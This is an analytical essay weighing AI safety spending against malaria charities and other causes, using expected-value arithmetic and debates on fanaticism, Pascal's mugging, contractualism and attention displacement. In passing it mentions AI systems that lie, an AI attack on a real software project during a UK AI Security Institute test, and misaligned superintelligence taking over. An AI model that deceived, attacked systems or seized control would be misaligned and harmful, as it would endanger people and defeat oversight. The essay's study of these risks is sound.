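
The best-known figures for climate adaptation measure how much money is needed, not how many people an extra billion dollars would protect. Inter Press Service cites UN estimates that developing countries will need $310 billion to $365 billion a year by 2035, about ten times what they receive. The lower figure comes from cost models and the higher one from countries' own plans.

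Trials of disaster protection are difficult because severe disasters are rare in any one place. If a coastal town has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year, a five-year study of its new sea wall has only about a 5% chance of including one. Researchers can measure the wall's height and cost, but they have to use flood models to estimate the damage it prevents.

Preventing wars is harder still to study, because success means that a war did not happen. Researchers cannot randomly assign peace talks to half the world's disputes. Mediators also tend to work where the danger is greatest, so countries with mediators may have more wars than countries without them even if mediation works.

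Suppose a war would kill 500,000 people. A $10 million peace effort would match health charities that save a life for $3,000 to $5,000 if it cut the chance of that war by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. An experienced diplomat might think this easy but could not prove it. Donors who fund peacebuilding therefore rely on the same kind of judgement as donors who fund AI safety, though diplomats at least have past wars to learn from.

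### What $1 billion would have to achieve against AI risk

To save as many people on average as the best health charities, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to reduce the risk of human extinction by

lives saved by the alternative ÷ people alive = 200,000 to 333,000 ÷ 8.2 billion

The requirement comes to 0.0024 to 0.0041 percentage points. At GiveWell's current averages of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, it is 0.0022 to 0.0035 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of lives would roughly double the requirement, because health charities mostly save young children. If additional health spending saves only one life per $13,000, the requirement falls to about 0.0009 percentage points.

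These look like tiny reductions, but how hard they are to achieve depends on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Chance that AI causes human extinction | Share of that risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% to 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate | 0.6% to 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% to 4.1% |
| 0.01% | 24% to 41% |

If $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, AI safety would achieve more per dollar than health charities at a risk of 1%, less at 0.1%, and about the same at the superforecasters' estimate. But the 1% reduction is a guess. If $1 billion removed only 0.01% of the risk, AI safety would achieve less per dollar than health charities even at a risk of 10%.

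A worker can similarly compare donating with working in AI safety. An engineer who could donate $50,000 a year to charities that save a life for $5,000 would save ten people a year. To do as much good in AI safety, the engineer would have to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 820 million each year. If all of the roughly 1,000 people in the field achieved that, together they would lower the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points a year. The comparison assumes that the engineer adds to the field's work, but an applicant who takes a job that an equally good candidate wanted may add very little.

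Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model in 2023 that compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter their own assumptions about a project, including the chance that it does nothing and the chance that it makes the risk worse. The model repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the ranges they entered. This helps users see which assumptions their conclusions depend on, but it doesn't test whether those assumptions are true.

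The chance of making things worse can greatly reduce a project's expected benefit. Suppose a $1 billion project has a 90% chance of doing nothing, a 7% chance of reducing the risk by some amount and a 3% chance of increasing it by the same amount. On average, it reduces the risk by only 4% of that amount. To match the health charities, it would have to reduce the risk by 0.06 to 0.1 percentage points when it succeeds. If success and harm were equally likely, the project would not reduce the risk on average, however large the risk was.

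### Measuring safety work

Nobody can directly observe a reduction in extinction risk of 0.0024 to 0.0041 percentage points, because it would prevent one extinction in roughly 25,000 to 41,000 worlds like ours, and we can study only one. 80,000 Hours accepts that progress is much harder to recognise on AI risk than on global health, and that people in the field disagree radically about what to do. It still thinks many research projects are likely to help at least a little.

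Researchers can measure some of what those projects produce. For example, a team that builds a tool to detect when an AI system is lying knows what the tool cost and can count the lies it catches in tests. To estimate how many lives the tool would save, someone must also judge whether it would work on a far more capable system, whether companies would use it, and whether they would stop in time when it detected lying. They must also judge how much of the total risk comes from systems that lie. For malaria medicine, researchers already have a count of child deaths in place of these judgments.

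Safety work can also backfire. The attack on a real software project in July 2026 happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and a test of a more powerful system might go worse. Early warnings about superintelligence helped inspire some of the people who now build advanced AI. A safety technique that works moderately well could lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

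These examples show that a donor should examine each project instead of assuming that anything called AI safety reduces the risk. They do not show that safety work does more harm than good, because a company that stops testing its models will still release them, and will know less about them. Donors should examine each health charity too, but surveys are likely to reveal a failed health programme within a few years.

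### Government budgets and cheap rules

Shulman and Thornley used a US government figure that values a life at $7 million. At that value, a $1 billion programme is worth its cost if it saves at least 143 Americans on average. Since about 340 million Americans are alive, the programme would need to cut the risk of extinction by 0.00004 percentage points, which is 60 to 100 times less than the malaria comparison requires.

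Passing the government's test shows that AI safety could be a better use of public money than many things governments already buy, such as some road improvements. It does not show that AI safety is a better use of money than malaria nets, which would pass a similar test by an enormous margin if the government valued foreign lives equally.

Regulation can cost the public even less. If a rule requiring companies to test their models and report serious incidents cost $10 million a year to enforce, it would have to cut the risk of extinction by 0.000024 to 0.000041 percentage points a year to do as much good per dollar as the health charities. A campaign for such a rule could be good value even with a small chance of success. If the rule would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a $10 million campaign would match the charities with a chance of between about one in 4,100 and one in 2,400 of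 getting it passed. Both the chance of success and the rule's effect are judgements, and campaigners are likely to be optimistic about both.

A rule also imposes burdens that do not appear in the government's budget. Companies have to pay for the tests, and customers may wait longer for useful products. If Bostrom is right that a safe superintelligence would prevent most deaths, delaying it by a single day would lead to almost as many deaths as $1 billion spent on health charities prevents. People who doubt that superintelligence would bring such benefits, or who expect that companies could do the tests without delaying anything, can disregard most of this harm.

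Cheap laws can reduce present harms too. A tobacco tax saves lives and raises money, and banning lead paint costs a government much less than treating the children poisoned by it. Anyone comparing an AI law with malaria nets should therefore also compare it with the best public-health laws, whose effects researchers can measure after a few countries have tried them.

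## Whether a chance of vast harm can outweigh certain harm

If only people now alive count, saving 200,000 lives and cutting the risk of extinction by 0.0024 percentage points have the same expected value. But health charities would almost certainly save many people, while the cut in risk amounts to a 1-in-41,000 chance of saving everyone. Some people reject expected value because it treats these as equal. Any chance of averting a disaster, however small, has a higher expected value than a given certain good if the disaster is large enough. Someone who always maximizes expected value would therefore let 200,000 children die for a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing a large enough disaster.

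This objection depends on how large the disaster can be. If 8.2 billion lives are at stake, a project needs at least a 1-in-41,000 chance of averting extinction to be worth as much as saving 200,000 people. Counting 100 trillion future lives lowers that threshold to one in 500 million, and if the stakes have no upper limit, no probability is too small. The objection is therefore much weaker against people who reject the future-generations argument.

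### Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet even if God probably does not exist, because the reward would be infinite. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a version with finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 simulated people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The stranger's number is incomparably larger. The threat is absurdly unlikely to be real, but the number is so large that weighing the deaths by their probability still favours paying. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than pay, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

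Bostrom (2009) uses smaller numbers in his version of the story, *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal hands over the wallet because he expects to gain 100 happy days on average and lose only one.

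One natural reply is that the mugger might just as easily do the opposite of what he says, but this removes the reason to pay only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. If people keep their word even slightly more often than they do the reverse, the difference multiplied by an enormous number still favours paying. Another reply is that anyone who pays will attract more muggers. That is a good reason to refuse a person who makes threats, but a small chance of a vast outcome can raise the same problem when nobody is trying to cheat anyone.

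Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* builds a mugging out of arguments about existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret group is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that only a brewery's vaccine laboratory can stop it. The stranger says the laboratory is £2 short on its electricity bill, so the descendant must buy the stranger a pint. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance and the brewery story a one-in-a-million chance, so the chance that both are true is one in a quadrillion. If humanity could otherwise have 10 quadrillion future people, the pint saves ten lives on average. The descendant objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but the pint still saves a tenth of a life on average, roughly 200 times as much as £2 spent on malaria nets.

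### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

It is hard to find a rule that justifies refusing the mugger and gives sensible results in other cases. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only a thousandth, so each seems well worth making. The person makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket that promised 10<sup>50,000</sup> years but had less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working.

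There are only three responses. A reckless person accepts every swap. A timid person refuses at some point, even though the extra risk is tiny and the next reward could be arbitrarily large. The third response is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which would make "better than" non-transitive, a very strange result. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave this third response aside. Recklessness, in their sense, is nearly the same as fanaticism, the view that a tiny probability of a large enough payoff can outweigh any certain good.

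Timidity is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose you have a 10% chance of drawing a raffle's golden ticket, which will save 1,000 people. A timid person might say that a 9.9% chance of saving more people would be no better, however many more it saved. Now change the raffle so that the golden ticket usually saves 10,000 people but one time in a hundred saves only 999. Almost everyone would call this an improvement. Keep making changes like this, each time greatly raising the larger number and lowering the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person must say that at least one of these obvious improvements was not an improvement.

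The usual explanation for timidity is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point extra lives add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas object that the importance of helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then depend on how many good things had happened in distant galaxies. If total value was already close to the limit, ending poverty would hardly matter. This should trouble people who put present suffering first, because a limit meant to stop enormous futures from outweighing help for today's poor could also make that help unimportant.

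*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts recklessness. In one case, a donor can spend $2,000 either on saving someone from malaria for certain or on research into computers that might one day support infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice even if its chance of success is one in 10<sup>100</sup>. People who disagree must either let their ranking of two gambles change when every payoff doubles, or let a tiny change in probability matter more than an enormous change in payoff. Some would also have to study ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help, because how well people lived there affects how close the world is to the limit.

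Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on a fingerprint match with a one-in-100 chance of being false as on one with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These findings are good reasons not to dismiss a 1% risk, but they are much weaker evidence that someone should sacrifice a life for a one-in-10<sup>100</sup> chance.

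Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that fanaticism looks worse the longer one thinks about it. In one example, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss creates two happy lives, on the second four, on the third eight, and so on. Each possible outcome adds one life to the expected total, and there are infinitely many, so a fanatic should value the gamble more highly than any result it could produce. Infinite rewards make the problem worse, because any chance of one outweighs every finite good. A consistent fanatic would therefore drop both malaria nets and AI safety in favour of whatever was most likely to produce an infinite good, such as eternal life.

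Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principles behind the argument about distant galaxies and a related argument of Wilkinson's are inconsistent with fanaticism. Narrower versions of the principles do support it, but every consistent view that remains is very strange. Christian Tarsney prefers a compromise that allows people to take such long shots but doesn't require it, according to a summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*.

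### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests treating very small probabilities as zero and then maximising expected value as usual. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 (Wikipedia, *Nicolausian discounting*). Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, just high enough to reject the offer from Bostrom's mugger. He argues that people live only once and make too few decisions for extreme long shots to average out. Wilkinson answers that this may justify caution with one's own life, but that the fate of the world depends on the choices of countless people, whose long shots will sometimes succeed.

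Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If the threshold is one in a million, a risk of one in 900,000 counts in full while a risk of one in 1.1 million is ignored. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who ignores a possibility also stops caring how unlikely or how bad it is. A factory manager using this threshold could let the chance of an explosion rise from one in a billion to one in two million without seeing any reason to object.

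The rule also depends on how finely one describes the possible outcomes. Suppose a raffle has ten million tickets, each with a different prize worth having. Each prize has a one-in-ten-million chance, so a person who ignored chances below one in a million would think the raffle worthless even though she is certain to win something. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests combining similar results before ignoring any. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version called tail discounting, which ignores only the very best and worst results, once their combined probability is small enough. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version either gives fanatical answers of its own or leads to circular preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with.

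Under other proposals, whether a small probability can be ignored depends on the evidence for it as well as its size. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes known chances, such as a lottery ticket's one-in-a-million chance of winning, from low degrees of belief that reflect ignorance about how the world works. Pascal's estimate of the chance that the mugger will pay him is of the second kind, because he has no idea how often magicians from another dimension keep their promises. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* similarly argues that rational people may ignore outlandish possibilities. Someone following such a rule can refuse the mugger without ignoring well-understood dangers that are just as unlikely. But the rule also requires people to agree on what counts as outlandish, and ten years ago many would have included superintelligence.

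### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

The Pascal's mugging objection fails if it rests only on AI catastrophe being too unlikely to consider. *ai risk is not a pascals wager* notes that most technologies, such as malaria vaccines, have a negligible chance of killing everyone, and nobody writes articles asking whether they will. Many AI researchers put the risk from AI at 1% or more, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is trillions of times higher than Pascal's figure for the mugger. For this reason, Price thinks Pascal's mugging is irrelevant to AI, though he accepts that it is a reasonable worry about some warnings.

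*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) finds this reply evasive. The reply may work for AI, if the estimates can be trusted, but it gives no guidance on dangers that really are very unlikely. It also leaves out the chance that a donor's own money will prevent the catastrophe, which can be tiny even when the catastrophe is likely. The table compares some of these chances. The three rows marked "break-even" give the chance that would make the spending as good as giving to health charities. The actual chance may differ.

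| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction by 2100, according to superforecasters | 1 in 260 |
| $1 billion spent on AI safety prevents extinction (break-even) | 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 24,000 |
| An American dies on a particular car trip | About 1 in 11 million |
| An American's vote decides a presidential election | About 1 in 60 million |
| A year of an AI safety engineer's work prevents extinction (break-even) | 1 in 820 million |
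| A $5,000 donation to AI safety prevents extinction (break-even) | 1 in 8.2 billion |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Bostrom's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The figure for voting is an average that Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin calculated for the 2008 election. If one candidate would make each of 340 million Americans $100 better off, a vote for that candidate is worth about $570 to the country on average, although it will almost certainly not change the result. Most people do not think such a voter is being tricked. The figure for car trips assumes three trips a day and a 0.1% chance of dying in a car accident over ten years. Nobody calls it fanatical to spend two seconds putting on a seat belt, although doing so on any one trip is very unlikely to save a life.

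*Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian* uses one in a million as a very conservative boundary, and argues that a risk of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 is far above it. But people who ignored every chance below one in a million would not fasten their seat belts unless they considered all their trips together. The risk over 11,000 trips is one in 1,000. Donors could likewise consider their gifts together. If the break-even figures were right, a gift of less than about $41 million to AI safety would fall below the one-in-a-million threshold by itself, but a billion-dollar fund made up of such gifts would be well above it. At Monton's threshold, even a gift of two cents would count.

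Barrett is more sympathetic to looking at each decision alone. In one of his examples, a donor can save 1,000 people for certain or fund research that has a one-in-10<sup>18</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>27</sup> happy lives. Under tail discounting, the donor should ignore such a small chance and save the 1,000. But if there is also a 1% chance that those 10<sup>27</sup> lives will exist whatever the donor does, that future is no longer extreme enough to ignore, and the donor should fund the research. Barrett thinks this makes no sense, because the donor's money is as unlikely to matter as before. He prefers to discount tiny chances of making a difference.

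People who accept tail discounting with a one-in-a-million threshold should care about every small reduction in a 1% risk of extinction, because 1% is far above the threshold. On Barrett's preferred view with the same threshold, a typical donor's chance of preventing extinction would count only as a tie-breaker. But if 200,000 people with $5,000 each to give all reasoned this way, they would turn down a $1 billion programme that might be well worth funding. Parliaments and large foundations avoid this problem because one of their decisions can change the risk by more than one in a million.

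Across a whole country, seat belts save thousands of people a year because crashes happen separately, whereas donations to AI safety all bear on one event. If the risk is 1%, there is a 99% chance that humanity would survive without any of those donations, and the money has no other chance to help. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that almost everyone would prefer to maximise expected value across a long series of decisions. That is persuasive for a foundation that funds hundreds of unrelated projects that are each unlikely to succeed, but less so for one that puts all its money into a single danger.

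Ignoring small chances may not be enough to reject longtermism. In *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that longtermism survives even if everyone discounts tiny probabilities, according to a summary of the paper.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

Most of these arguments assume that somebody knows the probabilities. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the rest black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No number of black balls makes both choices the better bet. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

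Whether ambiguity aversion favours malaria nets or AI safety depends on what a donor is cautious about. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is somewhere between 0.1% and 10%, and spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove a hundredth of it. A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference will consider the low end, where that spending saves 82,000 people on average and health charities would save at least 200,000 with the same money. If she wants to protect the world from the worst plausible danger instead, she will consider the high end, where spending the $1 billion on AI safety saves 8.2 million people on average.

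The precautionary principle also applies when probabilities are uncertain. Under the version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm that threatens to be serious or irreversible. The same reasoning supports testing advanced AI before anyone has proved it dangerous. Stronger versions would ban any activity that might cause a catastrophe, and these can contradict themselves. If superintelligence might kill everyone but might also prevent millions of deaths a year, both building it and refusing to build it could be disastrous, so the principle would forbid both. Precaution is most useful when the safeguard is cheap or easy to reverse.

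Price makes an argument of this kind for taking AI risk seriously even when the evidence is weak. He borrows a comparison between emergency rooms and criminal courts from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms investigate many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks a warning about extinction should be treated the way an emergency room treats chest pain, so dismissing it should require much better evidence than investigating it. But doctors test a patient with chest pain before they consider surgery, and weak evidence about AI likewise justifies research and inspections before anything more drastic.

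Cremer and Kemp argue more broadly that people who study existential risk use expected value where it is least reliable, with low and highly uncertain probabilities. Like Loi and colleagues, they object to the false precision of the numbers, which they say can also make contested values look objective. They suggest a simple threshold or a test of plausibility to keep attention away from highly improbable dangers, and they want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. Both proposals still require someone to judge what is plausible, but an open argument about that is easier to check than a number one person made up.

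Hilary Greaves, who co-wrote *The case for strong longtermism*, has described a deeper problem that she calls cluelessness. Helping a stranger across the road may delay a driver, change who he meets and alter who is born for centuries afterwards. Greaves thinks people can ignore such effects when they have no more reason to expect good ones than bad. Cases with real but conflicting reasons on each side are harder. Saving children from malaria may affect population growth, wages and carbon emissions, and nobody knows whether the total effect over several centuries is good or bad. AI safety has the same problem, because research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable.

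Balfour's mugger makes fun of this difficulty. He tells Pascal's descendant not to drive to one grocer because the descendant might crash into a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal's descendant answers that the other grocer's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in an aggressive mood. The mugger replies that the two stories are unlikely to have exactly equal probabilities, so anyone who maximises expected value must work out which is more likely before buying food. Cluelessness is a poor reason to choose malaria nets over AI safety, since the distant effects of both are unclear. It may be a reason to give more weight to foreseeable effects, which would favour malaria nets, but anyone who does this is no longer simply adding up expected value.

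### One certain death against many small risks

Some objections to the arithmetic apply even when the probabilities are not tiny. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to a particular girl who needs an operation, but few will be upset if lower taxes let a hospital decline and cause deaths that nobody can trace. The girl is an identified victim, and the hospital's future patients are statistical ones. The patients' deaths will be just as real, so many philosophers consider favoring the girl a bias. Others think that a person who is certain to die without help has a stronger claim to it than someone who will probably be fine.

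T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) questions whether small claims add up. In its example, an accident at a television station leaves a worker called Jones in severe pain, and freeing him would interrupt a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the station must free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. This view is part of Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.

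Alex Voorhoeve takes a middle position, on which smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough to be relevant. His test is whether a person could permissibly protect herself from the smaller harm rather than save a stranger from the larger one. On this test, saving enough people's legs can outweigh saving one life, because she could choose to save her own legs over a stranger's life, but preventing any number of headaches cannot, because she could not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

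Applying these views to risk requires a further choice. Johann Frick defends an "ex ante" version of contractualism, which weighs each person's complaint by the risk that person faces beforehand. On this view, a vaccine that will kill a few children is acceptable if every child is safer with it. An "ex post" version considers the people who will actually be harmed, even if nobody yet knows who they are.

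Suppose a rescue team can either save one trapped miner who will otherwise certainly die, or remove a 1% risk of death from each of 1,000 others. If the team saves the one miner, the expected number of deaths among the 1,000 is ten, whether they face separate risks or a shared one. If the risk is that their masks may fail separately, about ten will die, and the chance that nobody does is one in 23,000. If the risk is a single gas explosion that would kill all 1,000, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies.

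| View | 1,000 separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Help the 1,000 | Help the 1,000 |
| Strict priority for identified victims | Save the one | Save the one |
| Ex ante contractualism | Save the one | Save the one |
| Ex post contractualism | Help the 1,000 | Save the one |
| Limited aggregation of risks | Depends on whether a 1% risk is relevant | Depends on whether a 1% risk is relevant |
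| Ignoring chances below one in a million | Help the 1,000 | Help the 1,000 |

Ex ante contractualism favors saving the trapped miner in both cases because certain death is a far stronger complaint than a 1% risk of death. Ex post contractualism favors the larger group if the masks fail separately, since several people will almost certainly die, each with a complaint as strong as the trapped miner's, and the greater number of equal complaints prevails. If the danger is shared, it favors the miner, because there is only a 1% chance that anyone in the group will have such a complaint. This assumes that the ex post view weighs a complaint by the chance that somebody will have it, which some contractualists would reject.

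Under Voorhoeve's test, the team must ask whether a person could permissibly refuse to take a 1% risk of dying to save a stranger. Many people think she could, in which case the 1,000 claims count and together outweigh the one. Hardly anyone thinks she could refuse a one-in-a-billion risk, so claims that small would never outweigh a certain death, even if everyone alive had one, which would add up to more than eight expected deaths.

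The risk from superintelligence resembles the gas explosion, except that everyone alive is in the mine. That seems to favour helping people who are dying now, especially on the contractualist views. But malaria medicine also protects statistical victims, because nobody knows which of the 498 children in GiveWell's Nigerian example would die without it. A preference for identified victims therefore supports treating a child who is already gravely ill before paying for either malaria prevention or AI safety.

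Ex ante contractualism favours malaria medicine over an extra $1 billion for AI safety. The medicine reduces each child's risk of death by about a quarter of a percentage point in a season. At the break-even rate, the AI spending reduces each person's risk by 0.0024 to 0.0041 percentage points, so the child's claim is roughly 60 to 110 times as strong. But a policy that cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5% would reduce everyone's risk by half a percentage point. That would give each person, including that child, a claim about twice as strong as the child's claim to a season of medicine.

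## Whether work on one problem comes at the other's expense

Some people think the choice between relieving present suffering and reducing the risk from superintelligence is partly false. Health ministries, climate negotiators and AI regulators work at the same time, mostly with separate staff and budgets. A clinic that gives children malaria medicine and a laboratory that tests AI models rarely apply for the same money, and a government can inspect AI companies without cancelling its vaccine orders.

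*If Anyone Builds It* points out that nobody invests tens of billions of dollars in making viruses deadlier, while companies are spending a significant fraction of the world's economy on making AI more capable. This supports the view that work on AI risk need not come at the expense of work on present-day suffering. Much of what safety campaigners want is for these companies to spend less on making AI more capable, or to move some of the money to safety, and neither change would take anything from clinics.

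For anyone with a fixed amount of money or time, work on one problem comes at the other's expense. A donor with $5,000 can't give all of it to both causes, an engineer has only one career, and a legislature may have time for only one technology bill before an election. Conference agendas are limited too. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, which left one for democracy, rights and fairness. Researchers have begun to test how far society as a whole faces the same trade-off.

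### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Many critics assume that public attention is limited in the same way. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi tested this assumption in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All were in the United States except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Some read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about harms that AI already causes, or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later experiments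 they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the last. The headlines did not lower the same rating for present harms, which rose by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the 0.12-point rise could easily be chance. Participants in the last experiment thought AI more likely to cause the present harms than the existential ones, whatever they had read.

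One result partly supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the last and largest experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which is also consistent with no effect, so the earlier drop may have been due to chance.

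However, a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a senator can't spend the same hour on two bills. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That is sensible advice, but the experiments show only that people can evidently worry more in total, not that money or legislative time can expand in the same way.

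Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians and funders have done to test the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They break the argument into four supposed effects of such talk: more hype and investment, tech executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards future risks, and politicians writing laws about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms.

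Swoboda and colleagues found nearly the opposite of what critics fear in legislation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown, and that funders were still supporting organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

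This evidence can't show what would have happened without the extinction warnings. Every kind of concern about AI grew after ChatGPT appeared, and work on present harms might have grown faster without those warnings. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. Removing biased and abusive material from training data may protect people whom AI would otherwise treat unfairly, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. A company with one team for both jobs has to decide which to do first.

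### Evidence on climate, poverty and war

Nearly all of this research compares AI's possible future harms with its present ones. There is much less evidence on Richards and colleagues' broader claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from problems such as climate change and war. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were, but their main article does not report the answers.

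Work on AI alignment and control has probably not taken much money from development aid so far. Aid fell by about $41 billion between 2024 and 2025, while alignment and control work receives about $1 billion a year. Even if all of that money had come out of aid budgets, it would account for only about a fortieth of the fall.

Displacement is easier to find inside particular organisations. 80,000 Hours started with global health, but its small staff has to choose a subject, and researchers who might have studied poverty now study AI. Coefficient Giving has billions of dollars and can fund both, and the prospect of transformative AI has given it a reason to spend its global health money sooner.

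Experts' short-term concern about the environment dropped in the World Economic Forum's survey. More immediate worries, such as war between states, are a more likely explanation than attention moving to AI, because the same experts ranked AI near the bottom of risks over the next two years. A better test of whether AI displaces other concerns would be to have ordinary people divide a fixed sum between AI safety, climate, poverty and peace after reading different headlines.

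### How each problem affects the other

Data centres are the most direct link between AI and climate change. *AI-Driven Climate Change Pushes Frontline Communities Further Into Environmental Degradation and Poverty* (Karim, 2026) describes a meeting in New York about the gas turbines that power many of them. The turbines release formaldehyde and benzene, often near people who are already poor and in bad health. LaTricea Adams, who leads the group Young, Gifted, and Green, objected to companies that bring "nothing but pollution while we remain in poverty". Arif Ullah, one of the moderators, also cited the Anthropic researcher's resignation and used the warning about extinction to strengthen his case against data centres, so at that meeting, at least, one concern added support for the other.

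Some speakers blamed AI for worsening heatwaves, floods and wildfires, but this effect is harder to judge. A gas power station emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a very large data centre drawing one gigawatt from gas all year would emit about 3.5 million tonnes, or around 0.01% of the world's total. About a hundred of them would add 1%. That increase is worth preventing, but slowing AI would improve local air quality in places like Memphis far more than it would reduce climate damage in countries like Mozambique.

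AI could also relieve present suffering. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, wants to speed it up largely because of the medical progress and prosperity it could bring to billions of people alive today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that people should prepare for many challenges besides alignment, considers the objection that alignment is the only one worth working on now. According to this objection, a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would take over and make the other challenges irrelevant, while people could use an aligned one to solve them.

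The objection is about challenges that will mostly arise after superintelligence exists, and it fails for a disease that is already killing people. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024. At that rate, even if a superintelligence ended the disease in ten years, about 6 million people would die of it first. The objection seems stronger for slow problems, such as sea levels in 2100, but a government that stopped building sea walls would be relying on a superintelligence that may never exist to protect its coast.

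War and rivalry can make an AI catastrophe more likely. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the term "existential risk factor" for anything that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. The usual example is a war between great powers. They worry that a sense of an arms race between the United States and China could discourage cooperation and safety precautions, encourage autonomous weapons and make war more likely. Diplomacy that eases tensions between the two countries may therefore help both peace and AI safety.

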